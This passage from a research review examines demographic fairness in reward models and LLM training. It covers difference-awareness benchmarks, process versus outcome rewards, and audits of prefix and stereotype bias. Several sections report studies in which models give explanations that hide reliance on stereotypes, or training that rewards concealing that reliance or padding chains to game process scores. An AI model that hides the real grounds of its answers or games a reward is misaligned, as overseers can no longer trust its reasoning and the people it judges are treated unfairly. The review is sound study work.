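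A developer can use better sources to correct a descriptive error in a reward, but a normative error is an error only to someone who accepts the value behind the question.

The benchmark has two measures. Let $A$ be the number of questions on which the model picks the right group, $B$ the number on which it picks the wrong group, and $C$ the number on which it wrongly answers that there is no difference. Let $D+E$ be the number of equal-treatment questions on which it picks either group. Then

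$$\text{DiffAware}=\frac{A}{A+B+C},\qquad \text{CtxtAware}=\frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

Random answers score one third on both DiffAware and CtxtAware. A model that always picks the right group when it should, but also singles out a group in every equal-treatment question, scores 1 on DiffAware and 0.5 on CtxtAware. A model that picks the right group in 100 of the 1,000 questions where it should, and wrongly singles out a group 10 times, scores 0.1 on DiffAware and 0.91 on CtxtAware.

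Wang, Phan and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 families in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on older fairness tests, scoring at least 0.95, but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new measures, DiffAware and CtxtAware. More capable models had higher CtxtAware scores, but capability did not correlate with DiffAware scores.

The researchers also gave three of the larger models four prompts telling them to be unbiased. These prompts lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, most of all on normative questions. Some reversed correct factual answers. For example, a model that had correctly said women were over-represented in an occupation would then say neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged attention to group differences raised DiffAware on the normative questions, but generally lowered CtxtAware, because the models also singled out groups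 where they should not have.

The exact scores are sensitive to how the questions are formatted. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026) gave samples of the questions to 13 models in 22 formats, changing only how the options looked and whether the answer came before the explanation (*In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*). For a typical model and question set, format accounted for 90% of the variation in DiffAware and 85% in CtxtAware. The rest was variation between repeated runs, so these percentages do not compare the effect of format with real differences between models. But changing the format also changed the models' ranking, which weakens any conclusion drawn from ranking ten of them by capability. The drop under "be unbiased" prompts is better supported, since it compares each model with itself.

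The benchmark also has no medical questions, although medicine supplies some of the clearest cases for using an attribute.

### Invariant, dependent and agnostic prompts

To train on the selective requirement, a developer needs a label for every counterfactual pair. Demir and colleagues use three labels for pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender.

| Label | What the two prompts should receive | Example | All pairs | Pairs from health questions |
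|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user | 1,737 | 881 |
| Dependent | Answers that use the attribute | Notable female or male film-makers | 379 | 87 |
| Agnostic | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date | 466 | 176 |

A pair is dependent if the attribute makes one version factually impossible, or changes a health risk, the resources available, or which people an answer should list. Only 15% of all pairs and 8% of the health pairs met this standard. These shares come from one collection of prompts and two attributes, and would probably be higher for pregnancy or age. Still, they suggest that a reward can be invariant to the attribute on most everyday requests without giving up correct answers.

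Demir and colleagues then trained language models on a mixture of invariant, dependent and demographic-free prompts. They applied their corrections only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for everything else, because the two answers to a dependent pair can legitimately differ in many ways and no formula defines the right difference. One correction averages an answer's score under both versions of the prompt. The other pushes the two prompts' answers towards equal average scores when all the answers are scored under the same prompt.

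Three language models scored the answers to dependent prompts on whether they used the attribute judiciously, kept an appropriate tone and made real use of the information. The overall score fell during training with ordinary GRPO but stayed near its starting level with either correction. All the trained models used the attribute about equally, and more than the starting model did. The corrections therefore did not teach the models to ignore race and gender everywhere.

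A second test, using questions from Wang, Phan and colleagues' benchmark that require different treatment, was less favourable. Ordinary training and the averaging method improved accuracy, but the method that equalises average scores ended less accurate than both. Some of its pressure towards invariance may have affected prompts where the answer should depend on the attribute. The judges also agreed only moderately on dependent answers, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so small differences in their scores mean little.

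Demir and colleagues plan to release the paired prompts but not their scoring rubrics or dataset splits, because they do not want to make "ground truth claims" about which requests should ignore demographics. Their caution is understandable, since other developers might treat one team's labels as settled. But withholding the rubrics and splits also makes the labels harder to challenge, and the training results depend on those labels.

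### Whether blindness can make stereotypes worse

A model may also need to notice race to avoid a racial stereotype. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this by writing 9,232 matched prompts and comparing the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version Meta had aligned through post-training. Explicit prompts asked how strongly the model agreed that, say, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked it to pair the words itself. An unbiased model would reject the explicit statements and choose each implicit pairing equally often.

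Alignment cut biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, however, the share of answers that paired "black" with the negative, guilty or weapon-related word rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. When racially distinctive names replaced the colour words, the aligned model's share was only 38.5%.

Sun and colleagues think the aligned model interpreted "black" and "white" as colours, so its safeguards against racism did not activate. They tested this in the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying its activations for the two words into a prompt asking whether a word referred to race or colour. The aligned version favoured colour, while the base version was close to evenly split. Replacing the activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered implicit bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial lowered it to 42.4%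 and also reduced explicit bias.

The replacement experiment is cleaner than the fine-tuning experiment, because the fine-tuning examples included statements about workplace discrimination and may have taught the model to object to racism as well as to recognise race. The names result also limits the conclusion, since alignment evidently did not make the model associate Black people with guilt whenever race was clear. A link between the colour black and a revolver is not obviously a judgement about people, but Sun and colleagues count it as bias because a reader could plausibly take it as racial.

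Wang, Phan and colleagues found that instruction-tuned versions of five models scored higher than their base versions on both DiffAware and CtxtAware, which is a reason not to blame alignment in general.

The finding suggests a risk in the penalty of Wang, Zhao and colleagues, which pushes a reward model's internal representations of texts about different groups towards the same distribution. If that removed the information that a text concerns race, the reward model might no longer recognise racist answers, and so fail to mark them down. This is a conjecture, because Sun and colleagues studied language models, not reward models. A penalty on score differences within invariant pairs would carry less of this risk, because the reward model could still represent race internally.

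### Who decides when the attribute matters

The simplest rule leaves the decision to the user. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a study of speech models, counts tailoring to a speaker's age or gender as appropriate only when the speaker explicitly asks for it. This rule works for the film-makers and prevents a model from using the sound of a woman's voice to guess what she wants. But it fails a pregnant user who asks which painkiller to take and doesn't think to request advice for pregnant women.

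The public also disagrees about whether language systems should adapt to the user. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, changed names, roles, locations, dialect and style in requests to these systems and asked people how the systems should respond. Those who wanted adaptation cited social norms, cultural differences and accommodation of the user. Those who wanted identical treatment often feared false assumptions, or thought that systems could not adapt appropriately.

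Developers might instead let a language model decide. Demir and colleagues wrote their labelling policy with domain experts, then had GPT-5.6 Sol apply it. Other models have done badly at a similar task. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to decide whether group membership should matter before answering questions from the benchmark's four normative sets. Separating the steps gave a better DiffAware score than all four single-step methods in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

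Half the questions in each set call for different treatment, but in the first step Llama 3 8B labeled at least 98.9% of every set that way. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 96.7% of the questions about affirmative action and 10.6% of those about cultural appropriation. Some of the improvement in DiffAware may therefore come from a general tendency to treat groups differently. In two of the sets, replacing the model's label with the correct one barely changed the final answers.

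Demir and colleagues' labels may be much better because GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned at length from a detailed policy, whereas Zhang and colleagues allowed no written reasoning. But someone still had to write that policy, which treats positively framed requests as invariant by default. To label a request dependent, the model must cite the specific content that should differ. This requirement is sensible because others can check the reason given. In descriptive cases the reason can be a statute or a clinical guideline, but in normative cases it is a value, which developers should name. For instance, a reward that favours affirmative action reflects a position in a political dispute, even if its scores look like neutral measures of quality.

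### Base rates about groups and evidence about people

An exception for relevance could also let stereotypes back in, because some stereotypes are roughly true on average. Suppose a technical support assistant can give either simple step-by-step instructions or a short expert answer. Among users over 70, 70% need the steps and 30% want the expert answer. Among users under 40, the proportions are reversed, and the two groups are the same size. A reward with no information about the user ranks the right answer first half the time. Using age raises this to 70%.

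Ruth is 74 and used to run computer networks. She attaches a diagnostic log to her question. Suppose that, at any age, 90% of users who want the expert answer attach such a log, and only 5% of those who need the steps do. The probability that Ruth wants the expert answer is then

$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.05}\approx 0.89$$

A reward that relies on age still favours the simple steps. Those steps suit most people of Ruth's age, but her own message shows that she needs something else. Training on this reward would teach the assistant to talk down to her.

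The log alone would give the right ranking for 92.5% of users. Adding age would not change any rankings, because the log outweighs it in both groups. Age had improved accuracy only as a poor substitute for information already in the message. The film-maker request is different because gender is part of what the user asked for, and no other fact about the user could replace it.

A developer can test for this by swapping the attribute while keeping the individual evidence fixed. If changing Ruth's age to 34 reverses the ranking despite the log, the reward is using her age group in place of the evidence about her. Even with a calibrated reward that used both her age and the log, the expert answer would lead by 2.0 for Ruth and by 3.7 for a younger user with the same log, so training would favour it less strongly for her. Whether that is acceptable depends on the stakes. The gap matters little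 in technical support, but a similar gap in advice about whether to approve a loan would mean that an applicant needed stronger evidence because of their age.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, looked for this kind of substitution in seven language models. They gave each model demographic profiles of 1,000 people and asked it to predict each person's answers to 55 World Values Survey questions. The profiles improved five models' predictions. But in 80.8% of cases, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the typical answers of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. For answers from another member of the group, the figure was about 50%.

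That figure alone does not show that the models stereotyped anyone unfairly, because even the best possible forecast from only a profile stays close to the group average. The more relevant test replaced the profile with a conversation. GPT-5.1's figure fell to 32.4%, so its predictions moved away from the group's typical answers, but they did not become more accurate. Their average correlation with people's real answers was 0.61 with a profile, 0.58 with no information, and 0.54 to 0.57 with a conversation.

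Stereotypes can also return in the reasons a model gives. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to judge whether a question requires attention to group differences, by imitating explanations from a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 39% to 68%, mostly because the original model had answered yes far too often. But the explanations became more harmful on 435 of 1,624 test prompts, according to a toxicity classifier whose findings a second language model confirmed. In most of these cases, the trained model missed a harmful assumption that the original had identified, or made bias seem normal.

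Further training on safer explanations reduced the number to 119. This overstates how well the repair worked, because the safer explanations were written for the same 435 prompts. Pan and colleagues give the example of a Catholic diocese that wants to favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The law may allow this because of the nature of the job. A model can also generate an explanation that supports the same conclusion with the claim that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. A reward that checks only the conclusion would score both explanations equally.

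## The case for rewarding the grounds of an answer and not only its correctness

An outcome reward scores only a model's final answer, while a process reward scores the steps that led to it. In the diocese example, a process reward could penalize the explanation that appeals to Catholics' superior moral understanding.

Supporters of process rewards argue that a correct answer should not earn full reward if the model reached it through a protected attribute that has no proper bearing on the question. Their argument is partly about what people are owed. A court that refuses bail because of a defendant's record treats that defendant differently from a court that refuses it because of race, even if the defendant would have reoffended. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* that discrimination law governs decisions about liberty,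 jobs, credit and housing, and that anyone who automates these decisions must show that the reasoning is fair as well as the results. Supporters also argue that relying on a stereotype makes a model less reliable, because the stereotype gives the right answer only for people who fit it.

Swapping the word that names a protected attribute can show that the attribute changed the result, but not whether the change was legitimate. Someone who reads the model's reasoning can tell whether it answered a pregnant woman differently because it checked a medicine's safety in pregnancy or because it assumed she could not handle technical detail.

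### Two chains of reasoning, one verdict

Hall and colleagues asked a language model whether a defendant with 11 prior charges and a current drug charge was at high or low risk of reoffending. The model answered "high risk" in two chains of reasoning that gave different grounds. In one, it relied on the charges and wrote that the defendant's age and race did not necessarily indicate anything. In the other, it added that being African-American was "statistically associated with higher reoffending rates".

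If that verdict is correct, an outcome reward gives both chains the same credit. By the formula for the optimal trained model, the odds between two chains change only if their rewards differ. Training therefore raises the odds of both chains relative to chains that end in the wrong answer, but does not change the odds between the two. If the starting model cites race in a quarter of its correct chains on this prompt, the trained model does too. An outcome reward discourages a stereotype only through cases where it leads to a wrong answer.

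### A stereotype that is right 80% of the time

Those cases may be too few. Suppose each training task describes a project by a man and a woman and asks which of them wrote the software. In 80% of the tasks, the man did. A program checks the answer, so every reward is correct, unlike in the earlier example, where the reward model had learned to read a name.

The outcome reward doesn't distinguish a model that always picks the man from one that ignores gender and reads the description correctly 80% of the time. Both earn 0.8 on average, but the first is wrong in every case where a woman wrote the software.

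A capable model would combine the two approaches. Suppose the description settles the matter in 60% of tasks, regardless of the programmer, and leaves it open in the rest.

| Strategy | Average reward | Accuracy when the man wrote it | Accuracy when the woman wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the man | 0.80 | 100% | 0% |
| Read the description, guess evenly if it is unclear | 0.80 | 80% | 80% |
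| Read the description, pick the man if it is unclear | 0.92 | 100% | 60% |

Training on outcomes favours the last strategy, so even a model that reads well gains by adding the stereotype. The gain comes from cases about men, while accuracy on cases about women falls from 80% to 60%.

If the developer multiplies the reward by $g$ whenever a correct answer rests on gender, the last strategy earns $0.6 + 0.32g$. This is less than 0.8 only if $g$ is below 0.625, so a correct answer reached through the stereotype has to lose more than 37.5% of its reward. A smaller penalty would change nothing. A sufficient penalty would also reduce overall accuracy from 92% to 80%. Someone who cares only about the total number of errors will object, and a defender of the penalty has to reply that it matters who suffers the errors. Much of the conflict disappears if the model may answer "cannot tell" and this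 counts as correct when the description is unclear.

### Scoring the steps

BBQ is a multiple-choice benchmark that tests whether models fall back on stereotypes, both with and without enough information to answer. Hall and colleagues used it to train a fairness reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. Four Llama models generated 32 to 256 reasoning chains for each of 4,395 BBQ questions, about 255,000 steps in all. GPT-4o-mini labelled a step as biased if it used a stereotype, made assumptions about people based on their group, or showed some other preconception, and it applied this label to 53,500 steps. Hall and colleagues then trained the reward model, a language model with 1 billion parameters, to predict the labels.

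To decide a new case, a language model writes 32 chains. The fairness score $r_k$ of chain $k$ is the average predicted probability that its steps are unbiased. The chains then vote on the answer, with weights

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ gives more influence to fairness. For one defendant, a chain that called race neutral and concluded "low risk" scored 0.931, and a chain that cited race and concluded "high risk" scored 0.699. At $\tau=0.2$, the setting in most of the experiments, the fairer chain's vote counts 3.2 times as much. At $\tau=0.8$ it counts 1.3 times as much, and at $\tau=0.01$ the fairest chain decides almost alone.

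Hall and colleagues tested the method on three tasks outside BBQ, using a small Llama model to generate the chains. They compared the method with a single chain and with an unweighted vote of 32 chains.

- In predicting reoffending from the COMPAS data, the gap in false positives between African American and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%, with no loss of accuracy.
- In moderating online comments, the gaps between comments that mention different religions or sexual orientations shrank by up to 40%. Accuracy rose by about four points.
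- In inferring people's occupations from short biographies, a task related to screening job candidates, the gap in accuracy between men and women narrowed by more than 20%.

The method left large gaps. For religion, the differences in true and false positive rates had added up to more than 60 points, and it reduced that total by a little over ten. But a plain instruction to be fair did worse, because it reduced the gaps only in some cases and lowered accuracy a lot.

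Hall and colleagues also compared outcome and process rewards. A version trained to score whole chains by whether they ended in BBQ's correct answer increased the racial disparities on the COMPAS data. A version trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels for whole chains did about as well as the step-by-step scorer on COMPAS, but its gaps in comment moderation were more than ten points larger. Judging the grounds therefore helped, and judging them one step at a time helped further in one of the two tasks.

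The labels are the weak point. When three of the researchers labelled samples of steps themselves, they agreed with one another 88% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini 75% of the time. But most steps are unbiased, so labellers would often agree by chance. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.61 among the researchers and only 0.23 between them and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini often marked a step as biased merely for naming a group, and missed bias that was implicit or rested on invented details.

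The scorer seems to have inherited some of this. One chain mentioned a racial statistic but set it aside and scored 0.744, while another used the statistic in its verdict and scored 0.745. Averaging also dilutes the effect of a biased step. If one step scores 0.4 and the rest score 0.9, the average is 0.78 for a chain of four steps but 0.85 for a chain of ten. A model trained on these averages could therefore raise its score by padding its chains with high-scoring steps.

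A fairness score does not measure factual accuracy. In the chain that scored 0.931, a step that mistakenly described the defendant as a juvenile still scored 0.90, although the other chain gave the same defendant's age as 21. This is a good reason to combine a process reward with an outcome reward.

Process reward models in mathematics make similar errors. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, found that one such model accepted 95% of correct steps but rejected only 31% of incorrect ones. They blame training data in which correct steps far outnumber incorrect ones, an imbalance the fairness labels share. They also prove that more sampling does not solve the problem. If half of all chains are sound, and a scorer approves every sound chain and 30% of unsound ones, only 77% of approved chains are sound, however many the model generates.

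Hall and colleagues apply their scores only after the model has finished writing, and suggest reinforcement learning as future work. Their results show that fairness scores can improve a vote, but don't show what a language model would learn from training on those scores.

### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

More evidence about training comes from generative reward models, which write an assessment of two answers before naming the better one. Developers usually train them with an outcome reward for picking the answer people preferred.

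In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a right answer comes with wrong reasoning. This was extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When models judged pairs of answers, the rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained as a judge. They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, which is vast for a mathematics problem but only two for a comparison.

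Rewarding only correctness also rewards lucky guesses, which are more common when there are fewer options. Suppose a judge has sound grounds in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest. With two options, half the guesses are right, so a quarter of its correct verdicts are lucky, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 when there are 1,000 options. Many decisions about people have only two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, so an outcome reward is a poor check on reasoning in the cases where discrimination matters most.

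The rates of flawed assessments may be too high, however, because the researchers counted an assessment as flawed if it did not match the main points in a human judge's written explanation, and two people can have different good reasons for the same choice.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, show what outcome-only training does to a judge's grounds. Their judge lists the differences between two answers, marks each as material or immaterial, turns the material ones into criteria, applies the criteria and gives a verdict. It first learns the format from examples, then trains with GRPO on the reward

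$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict correct}] \times \frac{\text{total match with the reference reasons}}{\text{number of reference reasons}}$$

Only a correct verdict earns a reward, and the reward increases with how well the stated reasons match the reference list. Under a pure outcome reward, all correct assessments of a pair would earn the same, so GRPO would not favor the well-grounded ones. The matching is one-to-one and covers a limited number of claims, because otherwise the judge could earn credit with one vague remark or a very long list.

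The table shows results on pairs where human judges agreed. Evidence recall measures how much of the reference evidence the judge found. Spurious correctness measures how often the judge reached a correct verdict without matching evidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt with the same format | 68.2% | 42.1% | 27.6% |
| Examples only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
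| Examples, then outcome reward | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Examples, then outcome reward plus reward for reasons | 75.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Examples, then outcome reward multiplied by reward for reasons | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Outcome-only training more than doubled spurious correctness, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen a 0.6-point improvement. Multiplying the reward for the verdict by the reward for its reasons worked better than adding them, because a sum still rewards plausible reasons for a wrong verdict. The multiplied reward has an advantage in this test, since a language model wrote the reference evidence in the same form as the training targets. That advantage does not explain why the judge trained on outcomes lost so much of what it had learned from the examples.

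Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, found the same pattern with reasons written by human experts. After outcome-only training, the share of a judge's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they multiplied the reward for correct verdicts by a reward for matching the experts' reasons, the share fell to almost zero. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. They also used the judges to train language models, and the model trained with the judge rewarded for both verdicts and reasons scored 69% on a creative writing benchmark, against 62% for the model trained with the outcome-only judge.

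None of these three studies looked at race, gender or any other protected attribute. They show that outcome-only training can make a judge rely more on superficial cues, such as formatting, when those cues predict the verdict. A name or a dialect could be such a cue. Chen and colleagues already instruct their judge to treat style, length and decorative formatting as immaterial. A developer could add names and dialect to that list, but nobody has reported testing this.

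### When the stated reasons did not drive the answer

The main objection to process rewards is that they score what a model writes, which may not be what determined its answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one case the model called the applicant's debts too serious a concern, and in the other it wrote that good credit outweighed the same debts. It did not cite religion in either case, so a scorer looking for stereotypes would find nothing to mark down.

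Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12% of the cases where the decision changed. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found unstated effects of gender or race in every one. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points and favoured women and minorities, although the researchers caution that other features of the test cases may have influenced the direction. A model trained to reason at length was no more likely to mention such influences than a related model without that training.

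In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave five language models BBQ questions and compared bias in the written reasoning with bias in the answers. The correlation was below 0.6 in most cases, far from both zero and perfect. When they put unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers. This supports the case for process rewards, because it shows that written reasoning can influence an answer even if it does not fully explain it.

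The objection becomes more serious once a model trains on the process reward. In the software example, a model could pick the man whenever the description is unclear and invent a neutral reason. It would earn the full 0.92, because the penalty applies only to stereotypes the model states. Training would then favour hiding the stereotype over giving it up.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) found in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that preference training can have this effect. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to fill in a missing male or female pronoun in sentences about people such as a toolmaker or a dental assistant, and told it not to rely on stereotypes about gender and professions. For each training prompt, the model wrote ten responses with explanations. A reward model picked the best and the worst to form a preference pair for DPO.

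The researchers tested what had influenced an answer by replacing the occupation with a neutral word such as "person" and asking again. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model had picked the stereotypical pronoun, switched to the other pronoun when the occupation was removed, and had not acknowledged using a stereotype. The table gives results for two reward models, based on the majority of 16 responses to each of 315 sentences.

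| Training | Unfaithful explanations, smaller reward model | Unfaithful explanations, larger reward model | Stereotypical answers, smaller reward model | Stereotypical answers, larger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7% | 12.7% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary reward | 12.4% | 26.0% | 67.6% | 72.7% |
| Reward model told of any influence | 3.5% | 11.1% | 60.6% | 62.2% |
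| Reward model told of stereotypical influence only | 4.4% | 15.2% | 60.0% | 64.1% |

With the larger reward model, ordinary preference training doubled the rate of unfaithful explanations and made the answers more stereotypical, although every prompt included an instruction not to use stereotypes. With the smaller reward model, stereotypical answers increased but unfaithful explanations did not, partly because the model more often gave the same answers even when the occupation was left out.

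A companion experiment suggests how a reward can encourage concealment. The prompt gave a model the solution to a math problem and told the model not to use it. The larger reward model gave correct answers low scores when the model admitted using the solution and high scores when it did not mention it. A reward model that reads only the text cannot distinguish a model that followed the instruction from one that broke it without saying so.

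Ferreira and colleagues address this by giving the reward model that information. When building the training pairs, they ran each prompt again with the neutral word and compared the pronouns. If the pronoun had changed, they added a sentence to the response saying that the reasoning "used biases or stereotypes" about gender and professions. The reward model then scored the response with this sentence included, so hiding the influence no longer helped. One version added the sentence after any change of pronoun, and the other only when the original pronoun was stereotypical and the new one was not.

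With the larger reward model, unfaithful explanations fell from 26.0% to 11.1% in one version and 15.2% in the other. The difference between the two versions is small enough to be due to chance. Stereotypical answers also became less common, so the model did more than learn to acknowledge its use of stereotypes.

The method can produce false positives because it compares single sampled responses. A model that picks pronouns at random will give different pronouns half the time, and the first version would then add a confession even though the occupation had no influence. Sampling each prompt several times would give a better estimate but take more compute.

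The remedy also relies on the word swap, with the same limits, but now to test the model that wrote the answer instead of the reward model. "Person" can replace "toolmaker", but a dialect has no obvious neutral version. Developers must also think of an influence before they can test for it. Arcuschin and colleagues partly addressed this by having a language model propose possible influences from the task inputs alone. Besides gender and race, their search found an applicant's command of Spanish and the formality of a loan application. A lender and a civil rights lawyer might disagree about whether formal writing is an improper ground.

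## Whether reward models in use react to protected attributes

Audits of openly available reward models have found that most change their scores when a text mentions race, gender or religion, or when its dialect changes. The findings are much less consistent about which groups benefit. The same reward model can favour a group in one test and disfavour it in another, and some results change with the wording of the prompt.

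Most of these tests compare two answers to the same prompt, so prompt offsets do not affect them. The tests cover open models because few large companies publish the reward models behind their chatbots.

### An answer that begins "I am a woman"

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on replies from Reddit, a discussion site where readers vote on each other's comments. In each preference pair, the reply with more upvotes counted as the better one. The researchers then made two copies of a reply, put "I am a woman." before one and "I am a man." before the other, and recorded which copy the reward model preferred. They defined two measures:

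$$\omega(p_1,p_2)=w(p_1,p_2)-0.5,\qquad \alpha(p_1,p_2)=\mathrm{acc}(p_1,p_2)-\mathrm{acc}(\varnothing,\varnothing)$$

Here $w$ is the share of replies for which the copy with prefix $p_1$ beats the copy with prefix $p_2$. An indifferent reward model has $w=0.5$ and $\omega=0$. The size of $\omega$ is called auto-influence. The second measure, $\alpha$, compares ranking accuracy on real preference pairs without prefixes to accuracy when the better reply has prefix $p_1$ and the worse one has $p_2$. The size of $\alpha$ is called cross-influence.

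The table gives results for a reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on data from a legal advice forum. Without prefixes, the model ranked 79% of pairs correctly.

| Prefixes compared | First prefix wins on identical replies | Change in accuracy, first prefix on the better reply | Change in accuracy, first prefix on the worse reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 90.5% | +5.8 points | −9.2 points |
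| Woman against no prefix | 98.8% | +9.0 points | −18.0 points |
| Man against no prefix | 93.0% | +1.6 points | −3.7 points |
| Black against white | 79.4% | +7.2 points | −10.2 points |
| Black against no prefix | 99.4% | +8.0 points | −15.2 points |
| White against no prefix | 90.6% | +0.8 points | −4.7 points |

The largest fall in accuracy, 18 points, came when the worse reply began with "I am a woman" and the better one had no prefix. Only part of that fall is due to gender, because the reward model gave replies higher scores when they had any self-description. When both replies had one, accuracy fell 9 points if the woman's was on the worse reply, and the reward model still ranked about 70% of pairs correctly. Unless two replies are otherwise identical, the bonus for the woman's prefix changes which one ranks higher only if it exceeds their difference in quality, and usually it did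 not.

Kumar and colleagues repeated the test with seven language models of 350 million to 13 billion parameters. For the gender prefixes, the average win rate was 36 to 48 points from an even split (the maximum is 50), and accuracy changed by 4 to 14 points on average. They suggest that larger models resist the effect better, but accuracy changed slightly more in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in the 7-billion one, by 5.8 points versus 5.3 for gender and 7.7 versus 5.4 for race.

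Which groups the reward models favoured depended on their training data. On all four Reddit forums tested, they scored "I am a woman" above "I am a man". They also tended to score "I am black" above "I am hispanic", and both above "I am white", though less consistently. On a human resources forum, adding the man's prefix to the better reply and the woman's to the worse one lowered the Llama 2 7B model's accuracy to 47%, below chance. Reward models trained on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written answers generally gave higher scores to replies with no gender prefix, with little difference between woman and man, and scored white above black. A chatbot that claims to be a woman is making a false statement, so there is a good reason to score replies without a gender prefix higher in that dataset, but this doesn't explain scoring white above black.

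Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people don't normally write this way, and present the prefixes as a diagnostic tool. Their results show that a short statement of identity can change a reward model's choice, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, where identity is more likely to appear in the prompt or in small details.

### Where the preference came from

Kumar and colleagues trace the reaction mainly to the preference data. Before training, they asked each language model which of two replies was better. Flan-T5 strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon preferred the reverse. After training on the forum data, the models consistently favoured "woman" and "black". Because the models started with different preferences and ended with the same ones, they probably learned the shared preferences from the data.

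The experiment does not show what in the data caused this behavior. Readers may have upvoted replies that drew on personal experience, or replies from women may have been better on average. Counting how often such self-descriptions appear in the higher-voted and lower-voted replies would be a simple first check.

A reward model can also keep biases from the language model it started from, even after training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from two language models, Llama and Gemma, on the same preference pairs with the same settings. They then used the reward models to score one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words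 about relationships, such as "love". With about 77,000 pairs, the difference shrank during the first third of training and then levelled off. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs, and with that much data, reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both.

This experiment tested values, not protected attributes, so it does not contradict Kumar and colleagues. Both results would make sense if preference data override the starting model only on matters that many of the preference pairs address. Advice forums may contain many personal introductions, whereas few preference pairs depend on whether success is better than love.

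Kumar and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of prefixes by retraining the reward model on three versions of every training pair, with randomly chosen prefixes before the two replies and the original label unchanged. Random prefixes don't predict which reply won, so relying on them increases the training loss. The retrained model showed almost no preference between the man's and the woman's prefix, and adding prefixes changed its accuracy much less. Its accuracy on pairs without prefixes barely fell. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though by less than training with gender prefixes did.

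However, the repaired model clearly preferred replies with no prefix. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as the model recognising irrelevant information. The model treats the named groups alike, but it could also lower the score of an answer that mentions identity for a good reason.

### Stereotypes and pronouns

A reward model might ignore a bare statement of identity and still favour stereotypes. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models for such a preference, 16 of them dedicated reward models and 11 language models scored by their implicit reward. They used StereoSet, a dataset in which each sentence has three continuations. After "My professor is a Hispanic man", for example, the stereotypical continuation is "He came here illegally", the anti-stereotypical one is "He is a legal citizen", and the irrelevant one is "The knee was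 bruised".

They studied five well-known reward models in detail. The table shows their log-odds converted to percentages. All columns except the last give the share of pairs in which the anti-stereotypical continuation scored higher than the stereotypical one.

| Reward model | All | Race | Religion | Gender | Occupation | Stereotype scored above irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 49% | 57% | 60% | 36% | 42% | 87% |
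| ArmoRM 8B | 46% | 54% | 54% | 33% | 39% | 87% |
| INF-ORM 70B | 47% | 56% | 56% | 37% | 39% | 91% |
| InternLM2 7B | 59% | 67% | 67% | 48% | 52% | 44% |
| Eurus 7B | 45% | 50% | 58% | 36% | 40% | 95% |

Skywork prefers gender and occupational stereotypes but tends to avoid racial and religious ones, and these tendencies cancel out, so its overall figure of 49% looks neutral. The religion column is the least certain, since it is based on 78 pairs and only InternLM2's result clearly differs from an even split. The gender result holds more widely. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and 12 preferred occupational ones, while none significantly preferred the opposite in either category.

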